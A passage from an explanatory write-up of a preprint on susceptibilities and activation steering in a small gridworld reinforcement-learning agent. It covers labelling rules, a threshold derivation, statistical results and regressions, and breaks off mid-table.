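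Elliott and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, a physics term for when a system settles into a state that favours one direction even though its laws favour none. Many sets of weights produce an optimal policy, and training arrives at one that treats some directions differently from others.

The initial weights seem to determine which directions a network singles out. The researchers took two networks, one that clearly singled out Right and one that clearly singled out Left, and trained more networks from each one's initial weights with different random episodes. Every new network singled out the same direction as the original. They also measured the distance between networks' whole patterns of susceptibilities, which is near 0 for matching patterns and near 1 for unrelated ones. The average distance was 0.024 between networks with the same initial weights and 0.971 between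 networks with different ones.

This evidence covers only two initialisations, both chosen because their direction was so distinct. The preprint is also inconsistent about the number of runs, describing ten per initialisation but then reporting the outcome for "all five". Elliott and colleagues do not expect the finding to hold for reinforcement learning in general. Their grid is small and each update uses a very large batch of episodes, so random variation between episodes has little effect on the result.

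The training data can still override the initial weights. When the researchers drew 20% of the starting states from Right and the rest uniformly, Right became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 networks, compared with about 13% under uniform training. With 30% from Right, the number rose to 77. They computed these susceptibilities with uniform starting states, so the unequal sampling that complicates the α = 0.6 result cannot explain these results.

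### When does a direction count as distinguished?

The steering test needs a yes-or-no label for each direction, so the researchers derive a rule from the clusters. They use the susceptibilities of FF 2, the deepest internal layer, where the clusters separate most cleanly. For α = 1, a cardinal direction counts as distinguished if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities lies below the 1st percentile of those for all the diagonal states. For Right to qualify, almost every Right state must have a lower susceptibility than almost every diagonal state.

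This rule fails for α < 1 because the low cluster usually includes Down-Right, which is diagonal. Elliott and colleagues instead rank all eight groups by their median and look for the largest low-ranking set whose 95th percentile lies below the 5th percentile of the rest. When they tried a strict 99/1 rule on 20 networks trained at α = 0.6, it found no distinguished directions under the training distribution.

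The number of networks with at least one labeled direction depends on the labeling rule. The researchers compared several alternative rules, based on the gap between medians or the distance between means. Among the α = 1 networks, the loosest rule labeled at least one direction in 99 networks, and the strictest did so in only 5. There is no natural boundary between a distinguished direction and one that is only slightly different.

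When the search is run matters even more. After 2,000 updates, 80 of the 101 α = 1 networks had one or two distinguished directions. By the end of training, the same rule found any such directions in only 2 of 97 networks. The policy hardly changed in between, but the local learning coefficient typically fell to about a quarter of its value at the start of the optimal phase. Training apparently continues to simplify the network after its behaviour has settled. Labels for a steering test therefore have to come from early in the optimal phase, although the experimenter can steer the same network later.

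### A second measurement of the same asymmetry

To check the labels, Elliott and colleagues measured regret separately for each direction. They sampled perturbed versions of the whole network as before, then computed each version's average regret on the Right states, the Left states and so on. This direction-conditioned posterior regret shows how well the mouse performs from each side of the cheese after the weights are perturbed. The samples had to come from the overall distribution, because sampling for low regret on Right states alone would have produced a mouse that always walks left.

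Directions with lower susceptibility tended to have lower regret. Within each network, the researchers ranked the four cardinal directions by both measures and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0.8 if the orders differ only by swapping two adjacent ranks. Early in the optimal phase, the average correlation was 0.77 over 20 networks at α = 1 and 0.87 over 30 networks at α = 0.6.

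The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the two measures overlap. The formula for susceptibility already contains mean_all(D_s), the regret of each starting state when the whole network is disturbed, and direction-conditioned regret is the same quantity averaged over a direction. The researchers drew fresh samples for the check, so the correlation shows that the ordering is not due to sampling noise, but it cannot show that two unrelated methods find the same asymmetry.

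### What the labels depend on

The sampling settings determine how far the samples can move from the trained network. With too little movement, noise hides the differences in regret, and with too much, the samples behave like any poor policy and give no information about the trained network. Wrong settings can also make the sampler act as extra training, producing samples that outperform the original. Elliott and colleagues chose settings that gave stable local learning coefficients, but did not systematically test whether other settings would change the clusters.

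The sampled neighbourhood is fairly wide. With nβ = 1000, a coefficient of 329 means that the disturbed networks had on average 0.33 more regret than the trained one. Even a perfect mouse earns less than 1 in this task, so many of these networks must often fail to reach the cheese. The susceptibilities therefore describe how the policy breaks down under such disturbances as well as how it works when intact.

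The researchers can compute regret exactly and examine every state because the grid is small, moves are deterministic, and there are only 14,520 starting states. In a larger environment, they would have to estimate regret from sampled episodes, which would add noise, and could test only some of the states. Elliott and colleagues estimate that even on this small grid, the sampling for the preprint took about 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as training the networks.

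Singular learning theory also describes a Bayesian learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights, whereas REINFORCE follows a gradient from one setting to the next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* shows that the two broadly agree, since trained networks move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but it leaves the exact relationship as an open problem. The theory also assumes that an optimal policy always obtains the best possible return, which is true on this grid but not in most environments where chance plays a part. Susceptibilities are valid measurements of how a network responds to disturbed weights whether or not the theory applies, but interpreting a low value as a sign of a simpler algorithm depends on the theory. Elliott and colleagues therefore wanted a test that works on activations and involves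 neither regret nor a posterior.

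## How is resistance to steering measured, and why should a specialised module resist?

Elliott and colleagues measure resistance by pushing a layer's activation towards the value it would have if the cheese were on the mouse's other side. The steering threshold is how far they can push before the mouse stops choosing the move towards the cheese, so a higher threshold means more resistance.

### Finding the threshold for one state

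Take a Right state in which the mouse stands three cells to the right of the cheese, so the correct move is left. The measurement at one layer goes as follows:

1. Run the network on this state and record the layer's activation, a.
2. Reflect the cheese across the mouse, so that it lies three cells to the mouse's right. Run the network again and record the new activation, a_M.
3. Subtract to get the mirrored-cheese vector, v = a_M − a.
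4. Run the network on the original state, replace the layer's activation with a + s·v, and let the later layers score the four moves.
5. Find the smallest s at which left no longer has the highest score.

The new top move does not have to be right. A switch to up or down counts as well.

Turner and colleagues compare their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms" because the same vector is added whatever the input. Mini and colleagues also reuse one vector throughout a walk. Elliott and colleagues compute a new vector for each state and use it only in that state.

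Unlike the cheese vector from the maze study, the mirrored-cheese vector compares two scenes that both contain cheese but require opposite moves. This suits the open grid because the agent never sees a scene without cheese during training, whereas the mirrored scene is an ordinary starting state.

### The search and its exclusions

To find the threshold, the researchers first try s = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in order until the move changes. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the last scale that left the move unchanged and the first that changed it, until they know the threshold to within 0.01. For example, if the true threshold is 0.37, the move stays the same at 0.2 and changes at 0.5. The researchers next test the midpoint, 0.35, where the move stays the same, and then 0.425, where it changes. After five halvings, the interval runs from about 0.369 to 0.378.

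The coarse scan guards against non-monotonic responses. As s grows, the steered move occasionally changes more than once, for example from left to up and then to right. A binary search over the whole range would start at s = 50, which is so far from either real activation that the outcome could be almost anything. The scan can still miss a change that appears and disappears between two of the scales it tests, and the recorded threshold is then too high.

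Three kinds of state drop out of the average:

- states where the unsteered mouse does not choose the move towards the cheese;
- states where the reflected cheese would land on a wall or outside the grid;
- states where the move has not changed even at s = 100.

The rule about reflected cheese removes more than half of the states. Elliott and colleagues do not report how many, but the number can be calculated from the size of the grid. If the cheese is k cells from the mouse, the mouse also needs k open cells on its other side, which leaves 11 − 2k positions in a row of 11. For k from 1 to 5, that gives 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25 positions per row, so 275 of the 605 Right states remain. The other three directions lose the same share. In the remaining states, the mouse is on average 2.2 cells from the cheese, compared with 4 in the full set. The thresholds therefore describe the mouse's behaviour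 fairly close to the cheese, while the labels they are compared with come from the susceptibilities of all 605 states.

Diagonal states have no threshold. When the mouse is below and to the right of the cheese, an experimenter could reflect the cheese across the mouse's row, across its column or through the mouse itself, and Elliott and colleagues do not choose among these. Two moves are also correct in these states, so steering has no single move to overturn. The steering test at α < 1 can therefore include only the cardinal members of the low-susceptibility cluster.

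The researchers repeat the measurement separately at five layers: the outputs of the three convolutional blocks, FF 1 and FF 2. They leave out the policy layer because adding a vector directly to the four scores would not probe the network's internal computation.

### One number per network

Averaging the thresholds over the remaining states gives four numbers per layer, one for each cardinal direction. Elliott and colleagues reduce these to a single statistic for each network:

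X = (mean threshold of the distinguished directions) − (mean threshold of the other cardinal directions)

The distinguished directions were identified beforehand from the susceptibilities of FF 2, and the same labels are used for all five layers. According to Elliott and colleagues, these directions are usually visible in the susceptibilities of every layer, but least reliably in the first and last.

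Suppose a network's average thresholds at some layer are 0.60 for Right, 0.40 for Left, 0.52 for Up and 0.48 for Down, and Right is its only distinguished direction. Then X = 0.60 − (0.40 + 0.52 + 0.48)/3, which is about 0.13. A positive X means the distinguished directions resist steering more than the others.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the thresholds, so X averages zero over independently trained networks. The researchers test this with a one-sample t-test, which divides the average X by its standard error. Each network contributes one value, so the hundreds of states inside a network do not inflate the sample size. The test is two-sided, so a strongly negative average would also reject the null hypothesis. At α = 1, 79 of the 80 networks with one or two distinguished directions gave valid thresholds in all four directions.

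Rejecting this null hypothesis would show that the asymmetry in how the network responds to disturbed weights occurs together with the asymmetry in how it responds to steering. Concluding that the network uses separate algorithms would require a further argument.

### Why should a specialised module resist?

Elliott and colleagues argue that if the agent has learned different algorithms for different cardinal directions, the algorithms are likely to differ in how robust they are to steering. They expect that "the more specialized algorithm should be more robust to steering", so X should be positive. This prediction depends on several premises, and the preprint supports some of them much better than others.

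| Premise | Support in the preprint |
|---|---|
| A direction with low susceptibilities has a subroutine of its own | argued, with branching as a natural mechanism |
| This subroutine is more specialised than the rest of the network | argued in part for α < 1, where an earlier phase of training could have left a simple subroutine behind |
| Different algorithms differ in robustness to steering | assumed to be likely |
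| The more specialised algorithm is the more robust one | assumed |
| A direction's threshold reflects that direction's own subroutine | not discussed |

The evidence for a separate subroutine comes from the susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues point out that in a network with true branching, the two branches could differ in complexity even if they computed the same function, and that susceptibilities would reflect the difference. This shows that branching could produce the clusters but does not rule out other causes.

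The susceptibility argument is also about simplicity, whereas the steering argument is about specialisation, and a simple subroutine need not be specialised. For example, "move left when the cheese is to the left, and right when it is to the right" is simple but covers half of the cardinal states. At α = 0.6 the two ideas agree fairly well, because the subroutine that supposedly survives from phase 2 is simpler than the rest and also covers fewer groups of states. At α = 1 there is no phase 2, so the network could not have inherited such a subroutine from it.

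Simplicity might instead lead to resistance directly. If a low susceptibility means that the mouse's performance from a state survives disturbed weights, the same performance might survive disturbed activations. But the sampling moves thousands of weights at once, partly at random, while steering moves one activation along a line towards a particular other activation. A policy could easily tolerate one disturbance and not the other, so the definition of susceptibility does not by itself imply the prediction, and agreement between susceptibility and resistance to steering would be informative.

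The premise that specialisation brings robustness is not derived, and there are arguments for and against it. In its favour, a subroutine that handles only Right states can always output "left". It needs little information about exactly where the cheese is, so blurring that information should affect it little.

A specialised module might instead resist steering less. The mirrored-cheese vector pushes the activation from the class of Right states to the class of Left states, rather than just blurring the scene. Suppose the network first classifies a scene and then applies the matching subroutine. Steering before the classification would measure how soon the network stops classifying the scene as a Right state, and the quality of the subroutine would matter little. A specialised module that engages only for scenes closely resembling a Right state would then disengage early, so its direction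 would have a *lower* threshold. Either sign of X could therefore fit a specialised module, which makes the sign a weaker test of modularity than the prediction suggests.

### Why the threshold is at most 1

The table's last premise, that each direction's threshold reflects its own subroutine, can be checked with algebra. Elliott and colleagues do not analyse what values the threshold can take, so the derivation that follows is not theirs, but it uses only their definitions and their network's architecture.

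The network is sequential. Its convolutional blocks contain shortcuts around some of their internal layers, but no connection bypasses the output of a whole block, of FF 1 or of FF 2. The later layers therefore receive information about the scene only through the activation that the experimenter is steering.

At s = 1, steering replaces the whole activation with a_M, the activation from the mirrored scene, so the later layers produce exactly the mirrored scene's scores. If the mouse acts correctly in the mirrored scene, its top-scoring move is to go right, so the steered mouse no longer chooses left. The threshold for the original state is therefore at most 1 at every layer.

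This would not hold for every agent. The mouse's network is adapted from IMPALA, whose original version includes an LSTM, a memory unit that carries information from one time step to the next. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a simple feedforward network replaces the LSTM. With the LSTM, steering a convolutional block at s = 1 would replace the network's information about the current time step but not its memory of earlier ones, so the mouse might keep going left.

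The bound makes six of the ten scales in the coarse scan unnecessary whenever the mouse also acts correctly in the mirrored scene. The mouse's move can stay unchanged up to s = 2 only if it chooses the same move in both scenes, which is an error in one of them. The bound also removes a concern from the maze experiments, where a vector lost its original meaning at s = 20, because the steered activation here stays on the line between two real activations. A point on that line may still not resemble any scene the network has processed, so the later layers may respond to it oddly.

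### Opposite directions share a line

Reflecting the cheese turns our Right state into a Left state, and reflecting it again restores the Right state. The two measurements therefore run along the same line segment, between a and a_M, in opposite directions.

Let s_R be the threshold that starts from the Right state and s_L the one that starts from the Left state. Left is the top move on a stretch of length s_R that begins at a. Right is the top move on a stretch of length s_L that begins at a_M. The two stretches cannot overlap, because no activation can give both moves the highest score. The whole segment has length 1 in units of s, so

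s_R + s_L ≤ 1

The sum is exactly 1 if the top move along the segment is always left or right and switches between them exactly once. If up or down is the top move somewhere in the middle, the sum falls short of 1 by at least the length of that part. The inequality applies to the true smallest scales, so the measured sum could violate it slightly if the coarse scan overestimates a threshold.

The average thresholds for Right and Left also add up to at most 1, as long as the mouse acts correctly in all the states being averaged. This is because each of the 275 Right states that remain after the reflection rule is applied has exactly one partner among the 275 Left states, with the mouse in the same cell and the cheese equally far away. The same limit applies to the averages for Up and Down.

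The two thresholds of a pair share a unit of length. The vector from a_M to a is the vector from a to a_M with its sign reversed, so s = 0.5 changes the activation by the same distance from either end. A horizontal pair and a vertical pair don't necessarily share a unit. A layer may represent a left-right reflection with larger numbers than an up-down one, and s = 0.5 would then change the activation more for the horizontal pair.

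### Thresholds as ratios of margins

If the computation after the steered layer is linear, the threshold follows from the scores in the two scenes. The steered activation is a mixture of a and a_M with weights 1 − s and s, and a linear computation turns it into the same mixture of the two sets of scores. (Constant offsets in the later layer make no difference, because the weights add up to 1.)

Let m be the margin of left over right in the Right state, and m' the margin of right over left in its mirrored scene. At scale s, the margin of left over right is (1 − s)·m − s·m'. It reaches zero at

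s = m/(m + m')

The s = 0 row below shows the scores from the first example of a mouse to the right of the cheese. If the mirrored scene gives the scores in the s = 1 row, the margins are m = 6 and m' = 4.

| s | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Left and right tie at s = 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and beyond that point the mouse moves right. Starting from the mirrored scene, they tie at 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. The thresholds add up to 1 because up and down score below the leading move throughout. If up scored 1.5 in both scenes, it would overtake left at s = 0.5 and lead until s = 0.7. The thresholds would then be 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8 because up leads over the remaining 0.2 of the range.

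The thresholds depend only on the ratio of the margins. Margins of 60 and 40 give the same thresholds as 6 and 4, so by this measure a network that is ten times as decisive in every state is no harder to steer. A balanced pair has thresholds of 0.5 however large its margins are.

### Before or after the ReLU?

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, sits between FF 2 and the linear policy layer. Whether the formula applies exactly to FF 2 depends on whether activations are recorded before or after this ReLU. Elliott and colleagues say only that they record them "at the output" of each layer.

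If the researchers steer after the ReLU, only the linear policy layer remains, and the formula is exact unless up or down takes the lead first. The steered scores are then a mixture of two sets of scores that the network produces without steering, so the threshold can be calculated from those. The action probabilities would also be enough, because the margin between two moves is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The result would be identical to that of steering the four scores directly, which the researchers avoided because it would not probe the network's internals. In this case, the threshold at FF 2 depends only on the policy's output in two scenes, so two agents with identical probabilities in those scenes must have identical thresholds there, however they compute them.

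The formula is only approximate for steering before the ReLU. For example, a unit might have a pre-ReLU value of −2 in one scene and 4 in the other. Halfway between the scenes, steering before the ReLU gives 1, while steering after it gives 2, the midpoint of 0 and 4. Units active in only one of the two scenes therefore contribute less than they would in a straight mixture, and the threshold can move in either direction. The limit of 1 and the inequality for opposite directions hold in both cases because neither depends on linearity.

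At FF 1 and the convolutional blocks, at least one ReLU always follows the steering point, so thresholds there can contain information about the computation that the scores alone do not. The two-rule corridor agent shows how much the position of the intervention can matter. If its rules have unequal strengths, with a score of 3 × max(0, d) for right and 2 × max(0, −d) for left, then a target three cells away gives a margin of 9 when it is on the right and 6 when it is on the left.

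- Steering the two outputs of the max operations gives thresholds of 9/15 = 0.6 and 6/15 = 0.4.
- Steering d itself gives 0.5 on both sides, because the agent changes its move exactly when d passes through zero, however strong each rule is.

So one agent with two separate rules can look symmetrical at an early layer and lopsided at a later one. With the original, equal strengths, the thresholds are 0.5 at both layers, the same as for the agent with a single rule. Two algorithms can be equally robust, in which case the test will miss that there are two.

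### What opposite directions do to X

The link between opposite thresholds also restricts what X can register. Suppose that the thresholds of each opposite pair add up to exactly 1 and that Right is the only distinguished direction. Up and Down then contribute a fixed total of 1 to the average of the other directions, however they divide it between them, and

X = 4/3 × (mean Right threshold − 0.5)

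In the earlier example, Right had 0.60 and X was about 0.13. If Up and Down had been 0.90 and 0.10 instead of 0.52 and 0.48, X would not have changed. Although X compares one direction with three others, in this case it measures only the imbalance between Right and Left.

X adds up the imbalances of the two pairs when the distinguished directions are neighbours, such as Right and Down, but is zero by construction when they are opposites. A network with separate, highly specialised modules for Up and Down would therefore give no signal, because the test of each module pushes the activation towards the other. This hardly affects the α = 1 experiment, where only one of the 101 networks had an opposite pair distinguished, but it would be a serious limitation in an agent whose modules tended to come in opposite pairs.

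X can be positive even when opposites are balanced, if up or down sometimes wins in the middle of a horizontal segment, or left or right in the middle of a vertical one. For example, suppose Right and Left both have thresholds of 0.5, and Up and Down both have thresholds of 0.35. With Right distinguished, X is 0.5 − (0.5 + 0.35 + 0.35)/3 = 0.1, although Right resists no more than Left. Reporting the four averages separately would reveal this.

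When the Left and Right thresholds sum to nearly 1, resistance to steering in one direction means ease of steering in the other. A Right threshold of 0.6 then implies a Left threshold of about 0.4, so it cannot show on its own that the network handles Right states especially robustly. Starting from balanced margins of 5 and 5, a linear network reaches 0.6 if the margin in the Right state rises to 7.5 or if the margin in the Left state falls to about 3.3. The first change would fit a strong module for Right, and the second would fit poor handling of Left states. A general preference for moving left would raise one margin and lower the other. An experimenter would need the margins as well as the thresholds to tell these cases apart.

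## Do the marked directions resist steering, and does the pattern fit separate algorithms?

On average, the marked directions resist steering more than the others, at least in the deeper layers. Elliott and colleagues found this both in networks trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random and in networks trained with it often in the corner. Some of their other results are harder to explain with a separate subroutine. Resistance also appears where the susceptibilities single out no direction, and it grows while the susceptibility clusters fade.

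### The α = 1 test, layer by layer

The cleanest test uses networks trained at α = 1, where training favoured no direction. The researchers took labels and thresholds from 79 networks early in the optimal phase. X is the mean threshold of the distinguished directions minus that of the other cardinal directions.

| Layer steered | Average X | 95% interval | Networks with X above zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
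| Conv 1 | −0.025 | −0.043 to −0.006 | 37% | 0.011 |
| Conv 2 | +0.009 | −0.011 to +0.029 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Conv 3 | +0.073 | +0.050 to +0.096 | 68% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FF 1 | +0.080 | +0.057 to +0.102 | 72% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| FF 2 | +0.076 | +0.054 to +0.098 | 76% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

X has the predicted sign from Conv 3 onwards (Conv 3, FF 1 and FF 2). These three results are not independent, because they come from the same networks and labels. The FF 2 result may also be weaker evidence, because if the researchers steered after its ReLU, its thresholds follow from the action scores alone. Conv 3 and FF 1 don't have this problem, and the effect there is about as large.

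At Conv 1, the distinguished directions were slightly *easier* to steer. Elliott and colleagues do not discuss this result, which may be due to chance. A standard correction for testing five layers multiplies each p-value by five, which raises Conv 1's to 0.055.

Resistance appears at a surprising depth, given the susceptibilities. In the α = 1 network that the preprint shows in detail, a single pattern accounts for 96% of the variation in susceptibilities across states, and it comes almost entirely from Conv 1 and Conv 2. Yet steering the outputs of those two blocks shows no extra resistance. These findings are compatible, because an asymmetry that is invisible at one layer can be clear at a later one, as in the corridor agent with two rules of unequal strength. But the layer-by-layer results do not confirm that the asymmetry is in Conv 1 and Conv 2, as the susceptibilities suggest.

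### How large is the effect?

A p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the labels had nothing to do with the thresholds. It depends on the number of networks as well as the size of the effect. At FF 2, the average X is 0.75 times its standard deviation across networks. Multiplying 0.75 by √79 gives a t-statistic of 6.7, which corresponds to the tiny p-value. An equally large effect in only ten networks would give a t-statistic of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.04.

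If a network has one distinguished direction and the thresholds for each pair of opposite directions add up to 1, an X of 0.076 means a threshold of about 0.56 for the distinguished direction and 0.44 for its opposite. If the rest of the network were linear, the logit margin in the distinguished direction would be about a quarter larger than in the opposite one. This imbalance is modest, much smaller than one would see if the network had a module that steering could barely affect.

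The effect also varies between networks. At FF 2, about one network in four has an X with the wrong sign, so the labels predict resistance across a population of networks but not reliably in any single network.

### Adding Right states to training

The researchers also steered networks whose training they had biased towards Right, which helps because a correlation between labels and thresholds could have many causes. Right states make up about 4% of uniform starts, and the 20% mixture described earlier raises their share to 23%.

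This mixture also strengthened the steering effect. In the 60 of 100 networks where Right had become the only distinguished direction, the average X was 2.27 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.57 times in ordinary α = 1 networks with a single distinguished direction. If X follows a bell curve, it would have the predicted sign in about 99% of the first group and 72% of the second.

(The figure of 0.57 is lower than the 0.75 for all 79 networks at FF 2, probably because X adds up two imbalances when a network has two neighbouring distinguished directions.)

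The ratio could be higher because X is larger on average or because it varies less, and Elliott and colleagues do not report its average and its variation separately. Some of the difference may arise because every network has the same distinguished direction, which removes one source of variation.

The experiment shows that changing the training data can produce both low susceptibilities and resistance to steering in a chosen direction. It does not show that the resistance comes from a separate subroutine, because extra practice in Right states could also strengthen the leftward preference of a shared mechanism. Steering results for the 40 networks in which Right did not become the only distinguished direction would help test this, but the preprint does not give them. Those networks had the same extra practice, so if they resisted steering from Right just as much, the practice would explain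 the resistance better than the "distinguished" label does.

The researchers also tried a more refined intervention, using the susceptibilities to calculate which change in starting states should alter the separation between clusters, then training networks on the changed states. The results were not clear enough for them to pursue.

### Networks that often saw cheese in the corner

The effect is larger at α = 0.5 than at α = 1. At the start of phase 3, 66 of 104 networks had distinguished cardinal directions under the labelling rule, with an average X at FF 2 of +0.12. At the end of training only 41 did, but their average X was +0.25. If the distinguished directions are Right and Down, and the thresholds for opposite directions add up to 1, an X of 0.25 corresponds to thresholds of about 0.62 for Right and Down and 0.38 for Left and Up.

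Unequal training could contribute to this difference, since cheese in the corner never produces Left or Up states. At α = 0.5, an episode is three times as likely to start in a Right state as in a Left state, and three times as likely to start in a Down state as in an Up state.

The evidence is weaker at α = 0.6, where only 29 networks had distinguished cardinal directions at the start of phase 3 under the main labelling rule. The t-statistic was 2.6, which is significant at the 5% level but far below the 9.3 at α = 0.5.

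### Does the order of the directions match?

The labels reduce each direction to a yes or no. To use more of the information, Elliott and colleagues ranked the four cardinal directions in each network from lowest to highest susceptibility and from highest to lowest steering threshold. They averaged the correlation between the two rankings over networks. The susceptibilities come from sampling with either the network's own training distribution or uniformly placed cheese, which are the same at α = 1.

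| Training | Start, training distribution | Start, uniform | End, training distribution | End, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| α = 1 | same as uniform | 0.41 | same as uniform | 0.05 |

(For α = 0.6 at the start, the main text of the preprint gives 0.31 instead of 0.34.)

With four directions, a correlation of 0.4 is only moderate agreement. It results when the direction ranked first on one measure ranks third on the other, and the directions ranked second and third each move up a place. If the thresholds of each opposite pair add up to 1, the most and least resistant directions must be opposites, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.4 when the two lowest susceptibilities belong to opposite directions. The averages therefore somewhat understate how well the measures agree.

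By the end of training, the correlation remains strong only for α = 0.5 networks sampled with their own training distribution. Sampling the same networks with cheese placed uniformly lowers it from 0.49 to 0.16. The unequal frequency of starting states probably explains much of the remaining correlation, since it affects both training and sampling.

### Does the labelling rule matter?

The steering result does not depend much on how the researchers define a distinguished direction. They repeated the test with 15 variants of the labelling rule. At α = 1, every variant gave a positive and significant result early in the optimal phase, with t-statistics from 3.6 to 11.7. Thirteen variants were usable at α = 0.5, and all 13 gave significant results. At α = 0.6, one of the 13 usable variants failed, but it had labelled directions in only eight networks.

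The 15 rules divide the same measurements in different ways. Their agreement shows that the researchers did not get the result by choosing a favourable rule, but it does not provide evidence from additional networks.

The strength of the steering effect has no consistent relationship with how distinct the clusters are. If a more sharply separated cluster meant a more separate module, stricter rules should select networks with a stronger steering effect. The rules can be roughly compared by the ratio of the average X to its standard deviation, which is the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of networks. At α = 1, among the rules based on distances between means, this ratio falls from about 1.2 for the looser ones to 1.0 for the strictest. For the gap-based rules, it rises from 0.7 for the loosest to 1.0 for a moderately strict one, then dips to 0.8 before reaching 1.9 for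 the strictest, though that last figure comes from only five networks.

### Resistance where the susceptibilities single out nothing

At α = 0.5, Right and Down resist steering more than Left and Up in nearly all the networks, including those where the susceptibilities do not distinguish them. Elliott and colleagues divided the 104 networks into two groups and compared the same two pairs of directions in each:

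- In the 41 networks where the rule distinguished Right and Down, their thresholds were on average 0.25 higher than those of Left and Up.
- In the 63 networks where it did not, they were still 0.17 higher, with a t-statistic of 10.7.

About two thirds of the asymmetry is therefore present without the label. If the clusters identified the cause of the resistance, the difference should have been close to zero in the 63 networks.

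One possible defence is that the labels were assigned too late. The group sizes match the labels from the end of training, when the clusters had faded. Under the rule, 66 networks had distinguished directions at the start of phase 3, so at least 25 of the 63 had since lost their label.

The published averages suggest that using the early labels would not remove the problem. At the end of training, the gap between Right/Down and Left/Up averages 0.205 over all 104 networks. The 66 networks with early labels have an average X of 0.214. If their labels were mostly Right and Down, the gap in the other 38 must average about 0.19, so the two groups hardly differ.

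### What susceptibility adds to knowing the direction

This raises the possibility that, at α < 1, the susceptibilities simply rediscover that Right and Down resist more. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a regression, which predicts each direction's steering threshold at FF 2 from a weighted sum:

threshold ≈ a₁·f + a₂·χ_train + a₃·χ_uniform + b

Here f is 1 for Right and Down and 0 for Left and Up. The two χ terms are the direction's average FF 2 susceptibilities, one sampled with the network's own training distribution and the other with uniform cheese. The fit chooses a₁, a₂, a₃ and b to minimize the squared errors. If f captures everything useful, adding a χ term should not improve the predictions by more than chance.

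The data are 256 thresholds, four for each of 64 networks trained at α = 0.5. The table gives the share of variance explained, adjusted for the number of predictors, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. With 256 thresholds, each extra predictor adds a penalty of about 5.5 points to the BIC, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including.

| Predictors | Variance explained, start of phase 3 | BIC, start | Variance explained, end | BIC, end |
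|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 25.0% | −63.7 | 42.0% | −129.3 |
| χ_train | 25.2% | −64.1 | 36.6% | −106.5 |
| χ_uniform | 18.1% | −40.9 | 4.0% | −0.5 |
| f and χ_train | 25.5% | −60.9 | 43.7% | −132.3 |
| f and χ_uniform | 28.0% | −69.5 | 44.0% | −133.8 |
| all three | 27.8% | −64.3 | 45.0% | −133.8 |

At the start of phase 3, χ_train alone predicts the thresholds as well as f alone, but combining them barely improves the prediction. This matters for the α < 1 steering tests because their labels come from χ_train. In these networks, χ_train seems to contain little information about steering beyond the split between Right/Down and Left/Up.

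χ_uniform does add something. Together with f it gives the best BIC at the start, and raises the variance explained by three percentage points. An F-test, which asks whether an added predictor improves the fit by more than chance, gives p = 0.0008. At the end of training, either kind of susceptibility improves on f by about two points, with p-values of 0.004 for χ_train and 0.002 for χ_uniform.

These p-values are probably too small. The test treats the 256 thresholds as independent, but opposite thresholds in the same network add up to roughly 1, so one nearly determines the other. With half as many independent values, the same improvements would give p-values of about 0.02 to 0.04. Susceptibility would still add information, but the evidence for that would be much weaker.

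The results for the α = 0.6 networks support the susceptibilities more strongly as predictors. In a subset of 52 of these networks, the best model at the start of phase 3 used χ_uniform alone, and adding f did not improve the BIC.

### Resistance grows as the clusters fade

Several measures suggest that the network becomes simpler and more symmetrical during phase 3. Across ten networks trained at α = 0.6, the local learning coefficient fell almost without interruption (average rank correlation with training time of −0.99). The distance between the susceptibility clusters fell nearly as steadily (−0.96). The spread of regret across the four cardinal directions, measured in disturbed copies of the network, fell less steadily (−0.79).

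Results are less consistent for the Hessian trace, which sums how sharply regret curves as the weights move in different directions. The trace fell in all 28 networks tested at α = 1, to a median of 43% of its starting value, but in only 16 of 30 at α = 0.5.

If the clusters reflected separate subroutines that training gradually merged, the steering asymmetry should also shrink. Instead, it grows in Elliott and colleagues' averages, although they describe it as persisting. The table follows FF 2 with the choice of directions held fixed.

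| Networks and choice of directions | X early in the optimal phase | X at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, early labels | +0.076 | +0.127 |
| α = 0.5, early labels, sampled with the training distribution | +0.124 | +0.214 |
| α = 0.5, early labels, sampled with uniform cheese | +0.141 | +0.239 |
| α = 0.5, Right and Down in every network | +0.131 | +0.205 |

At α = 1, labels from the end of training are nearly useless. The original rule labels almost no networks at that point. The researchers relaxed it until it labelled 67 networks, but the average X was +0.024, with an interval that includes zero. Early labels predict the final resistance about five times as well. At α = 0.6, no late labelling rule gave a significant result either.

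Early labels are clearly better than late ones at α = 1 and α = 0.6, but their advantage is less clear at α = 0.5. At that strength, late labels give a higher average X (+0.254) than early labels (+0.214), although the late labels cover 41 networks and the early labels cover 66.

Resistance can grow while the policy barely changes, because small differences in probability can correspond to large differences in margin. Suppose the mouse moves correctly with probability 99.9% in a Right state and 99% in its mirrored scene, and nearly all the remaining probability falls on the opposite move. The margins are then 6.9 and 4.6, and if the later computation is linear, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. The difference in probability would hardly affect regret, so the steering asymmetry could double without the mouse performing noticeably better or worse.

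### Networks that skipped phase 2

If Right and Down resist steering because of a simple subroutine left over from phase 2, they should resist it more in networks that passed through that phase. Elliott and colleagues compared Right and Down with Left and Up in every network, whatever its labels, and found that at α = 0.5 the resistance was weaker in the networks that had passed through phase 2.

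| Training history | Networks | X at the start of phase 3 | X at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| skipped phase 2 | 25 | +0.193 | +0.297 |
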